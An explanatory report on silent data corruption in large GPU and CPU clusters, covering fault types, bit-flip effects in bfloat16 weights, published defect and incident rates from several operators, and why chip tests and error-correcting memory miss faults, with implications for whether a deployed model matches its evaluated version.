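# Silent data corruption in large clusters and trust in deployed model weights

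## What is silent data corruption, and what does it put in doubt?

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when computer hardware produces or stores a wrong value without signaling an error. Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* gives the example of a processor that adds 1 and 2 and gets 4, an error that neither the hardware nor the software catches. This almost never happens on a single computer. But companies train and run large AI models on clusters, groups of networked machines that share one job, and the largest clusters have tens of thousands of chips. With that many chips, the errors occur often enough to disrupt the work.

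Silent data corruption also matters for safety testing. Before releasing a model, developers run tests, some of which check for dangerous abilities or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The results are useful to the public only if the deployed model is the same one the developers tested. Nobody can confirm this just by looking, because a large model consists of billions of numbers, and a faulty chip can change one of them, or miscalculate while all of them are intact, without leaving an entry in any log.

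### Silent errors, reported errors and crashes

A hardware fault does not always corrupt data. The Open Compute Project, an industry body of data-centre operators and chip makers, sorts the outcomes of a fault into four categories. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adopts these categories for its study of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A fault is benign if the program's output is still correct. It is corrected if a protective circuit detects and repairs the damage, and a detected unrecoverable error if the circuit detects the damage but cannot repair it. It is silent data corruption (SDC) if the output is wrong and no circuit has flagged it.

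A crash is easier to deal with than silent corruption, because engineers learn at once that something has gone wrong. SDC can still end in a crash, but the crash then misleads them about the cause. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In one training job, a GPU corrupted the data used to send pieces of text to different parts of the model. The program stopped a few operations later because the sizes of two blocks of data no longer matched, and the error message pointed to code with nothing wrong in it.

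Most software has no defence against this, because its programmers assumed that a processor either works or stops. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021), an early account from Google, described processor cores that break this assumption. They pass the factory's tests but, once in service, occasionally return a wrong result. In one mundane case described by Meta, the owner of Facebook, a wrong computation left rows missing from the output of a data-processing program.

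Dimitris Gizopoulos, who studies computer reliability at the University of Athens, complains in a post on Computer Architecture Today that phrases like "SDC detection" make no sense, since an error that someone detects is no longer silent. Strictly, SDC is the effect, and the thing to detect is the defect that causes it. Most engineers use the phrase anyway, to mean adding a check of their own, such as repeating a calculation, to catch errors that would otherwise stay silent.

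### Lasting defects and stray particles

A particle of cosmic radiation can strike a chip and flip a bit, one of the 0s and 1s in which computers store data. This event, called a soft error, corrupts the data without damaging the chip.

The faults that worry operators of AI clusters mostly come from inside the chip. Some chips leave the factory with a flaw that the tests missed, and others develop one as they age. Here, a defective device means a chip with a lasting fault that corrupts data some of the time and otherwise works normally. Meta puts silent faults at about one per thousand devices, against one per million for soft errors, the transient faults that radiation can cause. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also treat radiation as a comparatively rare cause on the ground, but add that it could matter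 more in any future data centres in space.

A permanent defect can cause errors that come and go. A wire stuck at one value inside a multiplier can cause an error only when the calculation should have put the other value on it, and temperature, voltage and clock speed can also decide whether a weak circuit fails. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent faults in language model training, observes that most earlier work on deep learning had looked at transient faults instead. After a soft error, rerunning the job on the same chip will almost certainly give the right answer, but a defective device may go on corrupting every job it receives until someone identifies and removes it.

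### What the chips are computing

A language model consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that the operations use. This sequence is much the same from one model to the next. A model's weights store what it has learned.

Inference means using the finished model. The software turns the user's text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers in order. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

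Training is how the weights get their values, and it proceeds in steps. In each step the chips run a batch of example texts through the model and compute the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model predicted them. They then work backwards through the layers to find the gradient. This is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally they move every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

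new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient entry,

where the learning rate, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* explains, is a multiplier that controls the size of the change. Practical methods also keep running averages of past gradients. A large training run repeats the step many thousands of times.

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an error in one step can affect later ones. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the damage may appear only later, as a sudden jump in the loss or a failure to keep improving, or it may stay hidden and leave the final model somewhat worse. Some errors fade as training continues.

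The software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is one or more files containing the current weights and usually whatever else it needs to resume training after a failure. When training ends, the final checkpoint is the stored model.

Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. A layer typically takes a list of numbers *x* and produces a list *y*, in which each entry is a weighted sum of the entries of *x*. If the weights are arranged in a grid *W*, this is written *y* = *Wx*. Many pieces of text are processed together, so *x* and *y* become grids, *X* and *Y*. Training also works backwards through the layers, which takes two more multiplications per layer. If *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *Y*, then *GX*ᵀ is the gradient for the layer's weights, and *W*ᵀ*G* is the gradient that the preceding layer needs for its own calculation (ᵀ means that rows and columns are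 swapped). *All About Rooflines*, a chapter by Google DeepMind engineers in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". Altenbernd and colleagues cite measurements in which matrix multiplications take between 42.8% and 96.6% of the running time of language-model workloads.

### What error-correcting memory protects

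The standard defence against flipped bits in servers and data-centre GPUs is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores a few extra bits beside the data. In a common arrangement, every 64 bits of data get 8 check bits, each recording whether a particular set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The chip recomputes these checks when it reads the data back. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the circuit flips it back. Two flips produce a pattern that matches no single bit, so the circuit can report the error but not correct it. Three or more flips can look like a single flip or no error, so they can go undetected.

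NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, lists single-bit error correction among the memory features of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations. Crusoe, a cloud provider, tells customers in its support page *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping* that a double-bit error usually crashes the program. A crash makes the error noticeable, so it is not silent corruption.

These checks do not catch errors in arithmetic. If an adder returns 4 instead of 3, the memory computes check bits for the 4 and stores both. Every later check passes because the stored value has not changed. Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU with ECC on its memory and caches, and inserted permanent faults into the logic, one at a time. They recorded about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and about 28,000 in which the program hung or the hardware reported an error.

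### One weight, four flips

How much a flipped bit matters depends on which bit it is. Much of AI computing uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format from Google with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. *BFloat16* (Wang and Kanwar, 2019) explains that the exponent gets more bits than the fraction because Google's engineers had found that neural networks need a wide range of magnitudes far more than they need precision.

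Read the exponent bits as a whole number *E* and the fraction bits as a whole number *F*. For ordinary values, the number is then

± 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/128).

A weight of about 0.02 has *E* = 121 and *F* = 36, which gives 2⁻⁶ × 1.28125, or 0.02002. Its bits are 0 01111001 0100100.

| Bit that flips | Bits afterwards | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0 01111001 0100101 | 0.02014, a change of about 0.6% |
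| Sign bit | 1 01111001 0100100 | −0.02002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111000 0100100 | about 0.01 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11111001 0100100 | about 7 × 10³⁶ |

The case in the bottom row is not unusual, because nearly all weights are smaller than 2 in size, and any such number has a zero as its top exponent bit. If the number lies between 1 and 2, flipping that bit fills the exponent with ones, which the format reserves for infinity and for NaN ("not a number", the value returned for an undefined result). A NaN then spreads to the results of calculations that use it.

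Altenbernd and colleagues tested this with fault injection, which means flipping bits on purpose. They trained a small language model for 1,000 steps while flipping one chosen bit in some of the inputs to its matrix multiplications. Only flips in the upper five exponent bits had measurable effects, and flips in the top three of those produced NaNs. Flips in the sign bit and the fraction bits made no noticeable difference to the loss. Flipping the lowest exponent bit, which occasionally halved an input, had no visible effect either.

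Real faults are more varied than those in the table. About half of all the corrupted values that Tung and colleagues simulated had become zero, and fewer than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions involved a single bit. Exponent bits were the least likely to change, so the most destructive flip is rare, at least on the chip they modelled. A weight of 7 × 10³⁶ would also probably damage the output so badly that somebody would notice. It is harder to generalize about errors of intermediate size.

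### From the final checkpoint to an answer

After training, the developers load the final checkpoint onto some chips and run their evaluations. These evaluations are inference, so the results describe the weights together with the software and chips that ran the tests. The developers then copy the files to the data centres that will serve users, and may convert the weights to a more compact number format along the way. Each serving replica, a group of chips that holds one full copy of the weights and answers requests, loads its copy into memory. When a request arrives, the chips do the multiplications and the software turns the results into text. The running model can start to differ from the evaluated one at four points in this process.

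The stored file may differ from the intended one because a copy went wrong, someone uploaded the wrong version, or an attacker altered it. Converting the weights to another number format also changes the file, by design. Google Cloud documents that converting 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 rounds each one to the nearest available value, while converting back is exact because it only appends zeros. A 32-bit weight of 0.02 becomes 0.02002. Across the ordinary range, rounding changes a weight by up to about 0.4%, which is not much less than the change from flipping the last fraction bit of a bfloat16 weight. Conversion does this to nearly every weight in the model, even on healthy hardware.

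The weights in memory may be wrong even when the file they were loaded from is correct. ECC protects against most of this risk while the weights stay in memory, but Altenbernd and colleagues point out that some data paths lack this protection. A wrong weight in memory stays wrong for every request until the replica reloads its weights.

A model may compute incorrectly even when all its weights are correct. A defective device in one replica affects only the users whose requests are sent to that replica, and perhaps only some of those requests.

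Even without a fault, the serving software may compute something slightly different from what the evaluation software computed. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 changes nothing, whereas adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Chips usually keep running sums in 32 bits, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Zheng and colleagues ran one training configuration on several network layouts, which changed the order of additions, and the losses drifted apart by amounts they call non-trivial. Serving software also sets its own order of additions, and it controls larger influences on the output, such as the instructions that precede the user's text and how randomly each fragment of text is chosen.

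"The same model" can mean the same bytes, the same computation or the same behaviour. The bytes are the same if the file on the server matches the evaluated file in every bit. The computation is the same if identical input produces identical numbers at every step. The behaviour is the same if the model answers as the evaluated one did in the respects that the evaluation measured. A model can easily be the same in one sense but not in another. Two healthy replicas that add numbers in different orders have the same bytes and should behave the same, but they perform different computations. A converted model has different bytes but may behave no differently. Wang and Kanwar found that bfloat16 worked as well as the 32-bit format across a wide range of models. A defective device can hold an exact copy of the file and still give wrong answers.

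Safety evaluations are about a model's behaviour, which is harder to confirm than its stored bytes or the software that runs it. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can confirm the bytes because in practice it changes if any bit does. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it loaded, can extend the check to the software, but neither method checks whether the hardware multiplies correctly.

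## How often do chips in large clusters corrupt data?

The chance that a faulty chip corrupts a model's work depends on how many faulty chips are in service and how often they err. A few large operators have published counts relevant to both, but these are hard to compare because some operators tested their machines and reported how many were defective, while others monitored a training run and reported how many times they detected corruption.

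### Ordinary processors

The earliest counts cover CPUs (central processing units), the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. In 2021 Google reported "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines", meaning cores that occasionally miscompute. Meta reported hundreds of defective CPUs among hundreds of thousands of machines. Both figures are very roughly one per thousand machines, though either rate could be several times higher or lower. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) quote both figures in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* and suspect that the companies withheld exact numbers for business reasons.

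The units also differ, because Google counted cores and Meta counted whole processors, each of which contains many cores. About half of the faulty processors that Wang and colleagues found had a single defective core, and in the rest every core was defective.

Their own study, at the cloud division of the Chinese company Alibaba, is much more precise. Starting in January 2021, they spent 32 months running 633 test programs from the chip's manufacturer on more than a million CPUs in 28 data centres. The manufacturer confirmed every processor that they reported as faulty. The total came to 3.61 per ten thousand, or about one CPU in 2,800. (The paper prints this with the rare sign for "per ten thousand", which is easy to misread as a percentage and so to overstate a hundredfold.)

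Alibaba caught most of these faulty processors before they did any work for customers. It tested machines when they arrived from the factory, when they reached the data centre, and when it reinstalled their software before putting them to use. Those tests caught 3.262 per ten thousand. Regular tests of machines already in use caught another 0.348 per ten thousand, about one in 29,000. Faulty processors could still affect customers, because a round of regular tests takes months to cover the whole fleet and the team knew of faults that the test programs could not detect.

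The rate also varied more than a hundredfold across nine processor designs, from 0.082 to 9.29 per ten thousand, and newer designs did no better than older ones.

### One AI chip in a thousand

In 2025, Meta reported a rate of about one silent fault per thousand devices for AI hardware. Meta links this rate to the denser circuitry of accelerators, meaning GPUs and other specialized AI chips. It doesn't say how many devices the figure covers, over what period, or whether it includes chips that failed a test before entering service.

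Meta looks for faults in three ways. One set of tests runs during maintenance and covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. Another runs alongside normal work for milliseconds or seconds at a time and covers the fleet in days. The third method looks for cores on which applications fail in unusual ways, without running any tests. Meta reports that this method outperforms the tests by 41%, but does not say which method, if any, its one-per-thousand figure comes from.

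If the figure of one per thousand is accurate, a server with eight GPUs has about a 0.8% chance of containing a defective one. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would contain ten on average, and if defects occur at random, its chance of having none is about one in 22,000.

Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA do not appear to have released defect rates for their own fleets. Experts from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and elsewhere did write a white paper for the Open Compute Project on the risk silent data corruption poses to AI systems, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*.

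### Incidents in training runs

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 language model on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes six of them (1.4%) to SDC, 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to faults in the GPUs' main memory. The paper lists SDC among "suspected" hardware problems, so Meta may have inferred the cause in some of the six cases without proving it.

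The natural unit for such counts is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. Running 16,000 GPUs for 54 days takes about 21 million GPU-hours, so Llama 3's rate was one SDC interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

Google trains its Gemini models on its own AI chips, called TPUs. In *Gemini* (2023), it wrote that it could expect SDC to affect training "every week or two". This was an expectation rather than a count of observed events, and it can't be converted into a rate per chip because Google described the hardware only as a large fleet.

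Two years later, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported how often hardware corrupted steps in the model's training. The training software immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared the results device by device. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed genuine hardware corruption. That is 0.015% of all steps, or about one in 6,700. The run used several groups of 8,960 chips each. If a step took ten seconds, which is a guess, a corrupted step occurred every 18 or 19 hours.

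There were probably far fewer separate incidents than corrupted steps, which may explain why that rate sounds so much higher than one every week or two. A defective chip can corrupt several steps before it is removed from the job. Google's engineers typically needed a few minutes to identify one, which is long enough for a dozen or more steps at ten seconds each.

The fullest count comes from ByteDance. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a detector that runs alongside training and confirms an error only when a second computation disagrees with the first. In 35 million GPU-hours, including jobs on around 10,000 GPUs, they identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. In the other ByteDance study, Zheng and colleagues dealt with 40 incidents and examined 23 defective GPUs, ten from stress tests and 13 from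 live training. They give no rate, and the two teams may have counted some of the same GPUs.

The table puts the figures on a common scale of 10,000 chips or, for the early Google and Meta counts, 10,000 machines.

| Operator and hardware | Basis of the count | Equivalent for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, CPUs, 2021 | Rough estimate | About 10 defective cores |
| Meta, CPUs, 2021 | Rough estimate | About 10 defective CPUs |
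| Alibaba, CPUs, before use | Test programs | 3.3 defective CPUs |
| Alibaba, CPUs, in use | Regular tests | 0.35 defective CPUs |
| Meta, AI hardware, 2025 | Not stated | About 10 defective devices |
| Meta, Llama 3 training | Interruptions blamed on SDC | One incident every 15 days |
| ByteDance, training | Errors confirmed by recomputing | One incident every 8 days |

The rate per chip that Google expected for the first Gemini would be similar to those in the last two rows if the job used about 10,000 chips, and lower if it used more.

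ByteDance's rate looks nearly twice Llama 3's, but the underlying rates could be the same, because Llama 3 had only six events. If incidents occur at random, six events are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 1.6 million GPU-hours to one per 9.6 million. ByteDance's 18 events are compatible with a rate from one per 1.2 million to one per 3.3 million, which overlaps Llama 3's range.

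### From defective chips to incidents

Ten defective GPUs in a cluster and one incident every eight days are not competing estimates of the same thing. A defective GPU counts as defective even on days when it makes no mistakes, and a single one can cause many incidents. Converting between the two takes a further number:

incidents per day = defective chips in use × incidents per defective chip per day.

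With ten defective chips, one incident every eight days means each chip causes one about every 80 days. If each chip caused one a day, there would be ten incidents a day.

There is no typical value to put into the formula. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the training work that had raised the alarm, some defective GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others did so about once in 100 million attempts.

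ByteDance removes a GPU once it has confirmed a fault, which is why 13 faulty GPUs produced only 18 incidents. The incident rate therefore depends mostly on how quickly defective GPUs are found, and it falls as they are removed. Lei and colleagues recorded 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. If the halves contained equal numbers of GPU-hours, the later rate was one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours, the same as Llama 3's. The match could easily be luck, since the two rates are based on only five and six incidents.

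The number of GPU-hours also doesn't determine what share of GPUs was faulty. Thirteen faulty GPUs would be 1.3 per thousand if the 35 million GPU-hours came from 10,000 GPUs running for almost five months, but 0.3 per thousand if they came from 40,000 GPUs running for five weeks.

GPUs and CPUs can be compared more fairly by counting only the defects found in service and dividing by years of use. ByteDance found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about 4,000 GPU-years, which is a rate of 3.3 per thousand GPUs per year. Alibaba's regular tests found 0.035 faulty CPUs per thousand over 32 months. Even if the average CPU was in use for only one year of that period, the GPU rate would be more than 90 times the CPU rate. Both groups of chips had passed tests before entering service.

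Some of this gap must come from differences in method. ByteDance checked real work as it ran, whereas Alibaba ran test programs at long intervals. GPUs in training also work harder than most server CPUs. It is hard to say how much of the remaining difference comes from chip quality, and nobody seems to have run the same kind of check on both.

### Undercounting

Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents showed up as training failures, such as an unexpected NaN in the loss. Without the detector, ByteDance might have recorded only those three in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 12 million, and concluded that its GPUs were six times as reliable as they were.

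Meta's table lists six incidents for Llama 3 because they interrupted the job. If only one incident in six causes a visible failure, as at ByteDance, there were about 36 over the 54 days, or one every day and a half. This estimate is uncertain because the ratio comes from just three of 18 incidents at one company, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 41%. Meta's engineers may also have found some of the six by other means and then stopped the job themselves, in which case the two companies' counts aren't comparable. But if Meta's six are equivalent to ByteDance's three, even a 41% share would more than double the Llama 3 count.

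ByteDance's count is a minimum. To limit the slowdown to 0.86%, the detector checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications, and it did not cover some lighter operations. The company's other checks, which included periodically repeating whole training tasks, found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that the detector did not cover. Another GPU triggered six warnings in a month, but it remained a suspect because engineers could not reproduce a fault with their offline tools. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed others. The count also excludes any faulty GPUs removed by the stress test that every GPU had to pass before joining the training cluster.

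Counts of defective devices are also too low because a test can find only the faults it provokes. *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2026) carries the abstract of a study of more than 3,000 servers. The study used a method called ITHICA, which turns existing programs into tests that check individual instructions. These tests found 39% more defective servers than the programs' own checks did. If Alibaba's tests had the same gap, its total would rise only from 0.36 to 0.50 per thousand.

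The shortfall looks worse on GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found that the usual synthetic tests missed more than 60% of their defective GPUs, so an operator relying on such tests might have to multiply its count of defective GPUs by 2.5 or more. The timing of a test also matters. Alibaba caught nine in ten of its faulty CPUs before deployment, but ByteDance's tests before deployment caught only a quarter of its SDC cases, and about 40% appeared around a year later.

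*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), a paper on recovering from faulty matrix multiplications, concludes more strongly that the most damaging corruption goes uncounted. It relies partly on work showing that permanent GPU faults can distort a model's weights without producing a NaN or any anomaly in the loss. This is good evidence that serious corruption can escape notice, but weaker evidence that uncounted cases are worse than counted ones, because no one has a sample of the uncounted cases to compare. Many of them may be harmless, and ByteDance's 15 quiet incidents do not settle whether they are worse.

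### Chips that serve finished models

All the incident counts come from training, and there is almost no data on the chips that answer users' requests. Meta warns that corrupted inference results can affect thousands of users, and that engineers need costly monitoring at each stage to trace the source, but it gives no count. NVIDIA's *Silent errors in large scale LLM training*, the abstract of a conference talk, calls the effect of SDC on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood".

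Silent errors in serving software are easier to find. *Ekka* (2026), a study of automated diagnosis, gathered 90 of them from vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source systems for running language models. These software bugs don't show how often chips fail, but they make hardware faults harder to count, because an engineer who sees a strange answer has good reason to suspect the software first. ByteDance's engineers also suspected software first when problems arose in training, and sometimes lost weeks as a result.

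Silent corruption is harder to detect in inference than in training. During training, engineers can watch the loss curve. Many training jobs also compute the same values twice, because recomputing them for the backward pass takes less memory than storing them. ByteDance found 12 of its 18 incidents by checking whether two such results agreed. Inference has no backward pass, so getting a second result takes extra computation, and there is usually no known right answer from which to calculate a loss.

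The rates measured in training don't necessarily apply to serving. Serving a model involves different programs and often different number formats, and a defective chip may make errors on one kind of work but not another. How quickly operators remove defective chips matters even more. If nothing checks the calculations, a defective GPU can stay in service until a periodic test catches it.

A rough calculation suggests how much that delay could matter. Suppose that GPUs in a serving fleet become defective at the rate ByteDance saw, 3.3 per thousand per year, and that the operator tests each one every 60 days, the slow end of Meta's schedule. If the test catches every fault, a defective GPU stays in use for 30 days on average, and a fleet of 10,000 contains about three at any moment. If each test has only a 40% chance of catching a given fault, the average stay rises to 120 days and the fleet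 contains about eleven defective GPUs. Eleven in 10,000 is close to Meta's rate of one per thousand, but every input is uncertain enough that the match may be a coincidence.

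## Why do chip tests and error-correcting memory miss the faults?

*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes the several rounds of testing that Meta's chips go through before use. The manufacturer runs automated tests on every chip, but it has millions to test, so longer tests slow production. The firm that assembles the racks then tests them for a few days to a week, and the data centre runs its own tests for a few hours to a couple of days. Testing used to stop there, because operators expected a chip that failed later to report the failure.

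A defective device can pass all of these tests if its fault develops afterwards, or if the tests never run the calculation that the device gets wrong. The most detailed evidence of how this happens comes from the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined at ByteDance.

### Faults that appear with age

A quarter of ByteDance's cases came to light before deployment, 25% appeared within the first two months of service, another 10% within six months, and 40% around the one-year mark. Once a GPU began to make errors, it typically made them more often over time. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy computation puts electrical stress on the circuits and gradually changes their resistance, until some of the arithmetic comes out wrong.

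Zheng and colleagues conclude that the faults come from wear, not manufacturing. The dates alone cannot establish this, because they only show when an error was first noticed. A GPU that makes an error once in 100 million attempts could have had its fault since the factory, and the fault could have gone unnoticed for a year. Meta has clearer evidence, though from a single device. Dixit and colleagues ran the same sequence of computations on it once a day, and it started to fail after six months. Together with the rising error rates, this makes it hard to dismiss ageing as a cause, and tests before deployment cannot find faults that develop later.

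### Faults in one part of the chip

The common GPU stress tests multiply large matrices over and over, but matrix multiplication first exposed the fault on only four of the 23 GPUs. On another four, the fault first appeared in an operation for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network. On three, it first appeared in FlashAttention, a fast method for the step in which a model relates the pieces of a text to one another. The remaining 12 GPUs were split evenly among six other kinds of operation, including one that takes an average. The count covers only the first operation in which engineers found an error, so some of the other 19 GPUs may also have made errors in matrix multiplication.

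The number format matters too. NVIDIA GPUs have general arithmetic units, called CUDA cores, and separate units for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores. Zheng and colleagues repeated matrix multiplication on the four GPUs that had failed at it, using both kinds of unit and several formats.

| GPU | CUDA cores, 32-bit | CUDA cores, 64-bit | Tensor Cores, bfloat16 | Tensor Cores, standard 16-bit | Tensor Cores, TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | Tensor Cores, 8-bit integers |
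|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

All four GPUs gave correct results in bfloat16, the usual format for training language models, so a stress test that used only bfloat16 would have passed them all. The study's explanation is that circuits for high-precision arithmetic are larger and have more transistors that could fail.

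Four GPUs are too few to show that bfloat16 arithmetic is safe, and the other ByteDance team, Lei and colleagues, found a GPU that got it wrong. They traced the fault to a single execution unit, one of the many blocks of circuitry on a GPU that do arithmetic in parallel. The unit's matrix circuits gave wrong answers for bfloat16 inputs, while its general circuits handled those inputs correctly. The errors formed a regular pattern in one region of the 768 by 2,048 output grid, mostly in runs of four wrong numbers. A test that ran only on other units would have missed the fault.

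### Faults that depend on the numbers

Meta's missing rows came from a faulty processor that returned 0 for 1.1 to the power of 53, when the correct answer is about 156.24. Dixit and colleagues report many processors that got most calculations right but always failed on a small subset, because of the particular bit patterns involved.

GPUs behave similarly. Zheng and colleagues ran the same type of matrix multiplication on three defective GPUs, using inputs of different sizes. In 32-bit arithmetic, two of the GPUs made errors across the whole range, and the third made them only within certain bands of values. In 64-bit arithmetic, one GPU got every result wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, while another was wrong less than 1% of the time. The errors also varied in size, and one GPU's averaged less than 0.001, which is small enough for later steps of a calculation to hide easily.

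Testing every possible input is impractical for most formats. A circuit that does two billion multiplications a second could multiply the roughly 4.3 billion possible pairs of bfloat16 numbers in about two seconds, but it would need about 290 years for the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers. Even the bfloat16 test would check only single products, whereas a matrix unit multiplies many pairs and adds the products.

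A chip that gives the correct answer for an input once may also get it wrong later. Dixit and colleagues found that errors in a faulty device could be triggered by changes in voltage, current and clock speed, and by conditions in a particular data centre, such as a hot spot around a group of busy servers.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose that one run of a test has a probability *p* of exposing a fault, and that the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all look normal is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

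*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works for small *p*, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

In the replays by Zheng and colleagues, the failure rate ranged from 100% to 0.000001%. A GPU at the top of that range fails on the first run, but the number of runs needed to see a failure grows quickly as the rate falls.

| Chance that one run exposes the fault | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at one second per run |
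|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 5 minutes |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 0.000001% | About 300 million | 9.5 years |

Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU that had already corrupted a training job. The loss went wrong in only one run. If the true rate was one in 50, they would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of catching the fault, and a batch of 50 would miss it more than a third of the time. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication and estimated its error rate at two in a billion. That rate is presumably per number in the output, not per multiplication, because they saw errors after repeating the multiplication only 920,000 times.

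The formula also overstates how well generic tests detect faults. The rates in ByteDance's study come from replaying the work that triggered the fault, and a test with other operations or numbers would probably have a lower *p*. If the test never produces the conditions the fault requires, *p* is zero and repeating the test doesn't help. ByteDance therefore diagnoses suspect GPUs by replaying the production job.

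### What the sensors and ECC show

It would be much easier to find defective GPUs if they ran hot or logged more memory errors than healthy ones. Zheng and colleagues looked for such signs and found none. The number of errors that ECC reported had no correlation with silent corruption. Clock speeds and temperatures looked normal, and the status registers and hardware error reports matched those of healthy GPUs. (The GPU that took 50 times too long would have failed a simple speed test, but only in 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use.)

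The ECC result makes sense if the faults lie in the arithmetic circuits, which ECC does not check. According to the same study, memory was not a source of the corruption at ByteDance. But Lei and colleagues, at the same company, describe a case in which it was. During training, a GPU saved a 32-bit number in its main memory, and by the time it read the number back for the backward pass, one bit had changed from 0 to 1. ECC is designed to correct single flipped bits, but it neither corrected nor reported this one. The error was discovered only because the training software computed the affected result a second time and got a different answer.

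Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC itself may have failed. The bit may instead have flipped on its way into or out of memory. ECC cannot help if a number changes before the circuit computes its check bits or after the circuit has verified them. This is only one case, and ECC corrects a large number of flips every day, but it means that a clean ECC log does not prove the weights in a GPU's memory are intact.

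### Testing machines that are already in service

Faults can appear at any age, so operators have to keep testing machines after deployment. Meta uses three methods. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance, Ripple runs very short tests alongside normal work, and Hardware Sentinel monitors for unusual application failures without running tests.

Dixit and colleagues compared Fleetscanner and Ripple on a large subset of one family of CPU defects, using about three years of data. The test lengths in the table are averages calculated from their totals.

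| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a test | About 1 minute | About 0.04 seconds |
| Share of detected faults that it found | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only it found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |

Fleetscanner's tests can run longer and disrupt the machine more, which helps explain why it found faults that Ripple missed. Ripple also found some that Fleetscanner missed, because Ripple makes the chip switch constantly between tests and ordinary work, and certain defects cause errors only during those switches.

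The percentages are shares of the faults that at least one method found, so they exclude any that both missed. Ripple found 70 of every 93 faults that Fleetscanner found, or about 75%. If the methods were independent, Ripple would also have found about 75% of all faults. Its 77 of every 100 detected faults would then imply a total of about 102, so the two methods together would have missed about 2%. The true share could be much larger, because Meta adapted Ripple's tests from the ones it ran during maintenance, and a calculation missing from one set is probably missing from the other.

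According to Meta (2022), Fleetscanner tested each machine about once every 180 days on average. By 2025, Meta had cut that interval to between 45 and 60 days. More frequent testing shortens the time a detectable fault stays in service, but it does not catch faults that the tests cannot trigger.

Hardware Sentinel avoids that limit by relying on the failures of real applications, and Meta reports that it outperforms the tests. But Zheng and colleagues found that it caught only 17.5% of the defective GPUs in a trial at ByteDance. It can find a fault only if something visibly fails, and a GPU that returns slightly wrong numbers may never cause a visible failure. ByteDance adapted the method to GPUs itself, so Meta's version might do better.

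### How much do vendor diagnostics catch?

NVIDIA supplies a diagnostic tool called Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD), which runs a series of stress tests on a GPU. ByteDance has published three different estimates of how well such vendor tools work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that EUD found 70% of defective GPUs in production. Zheng and colleagues reported 30% for the same tool. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics for hours on eight machines that had previously corrupted data, and the diagnostics caught two.

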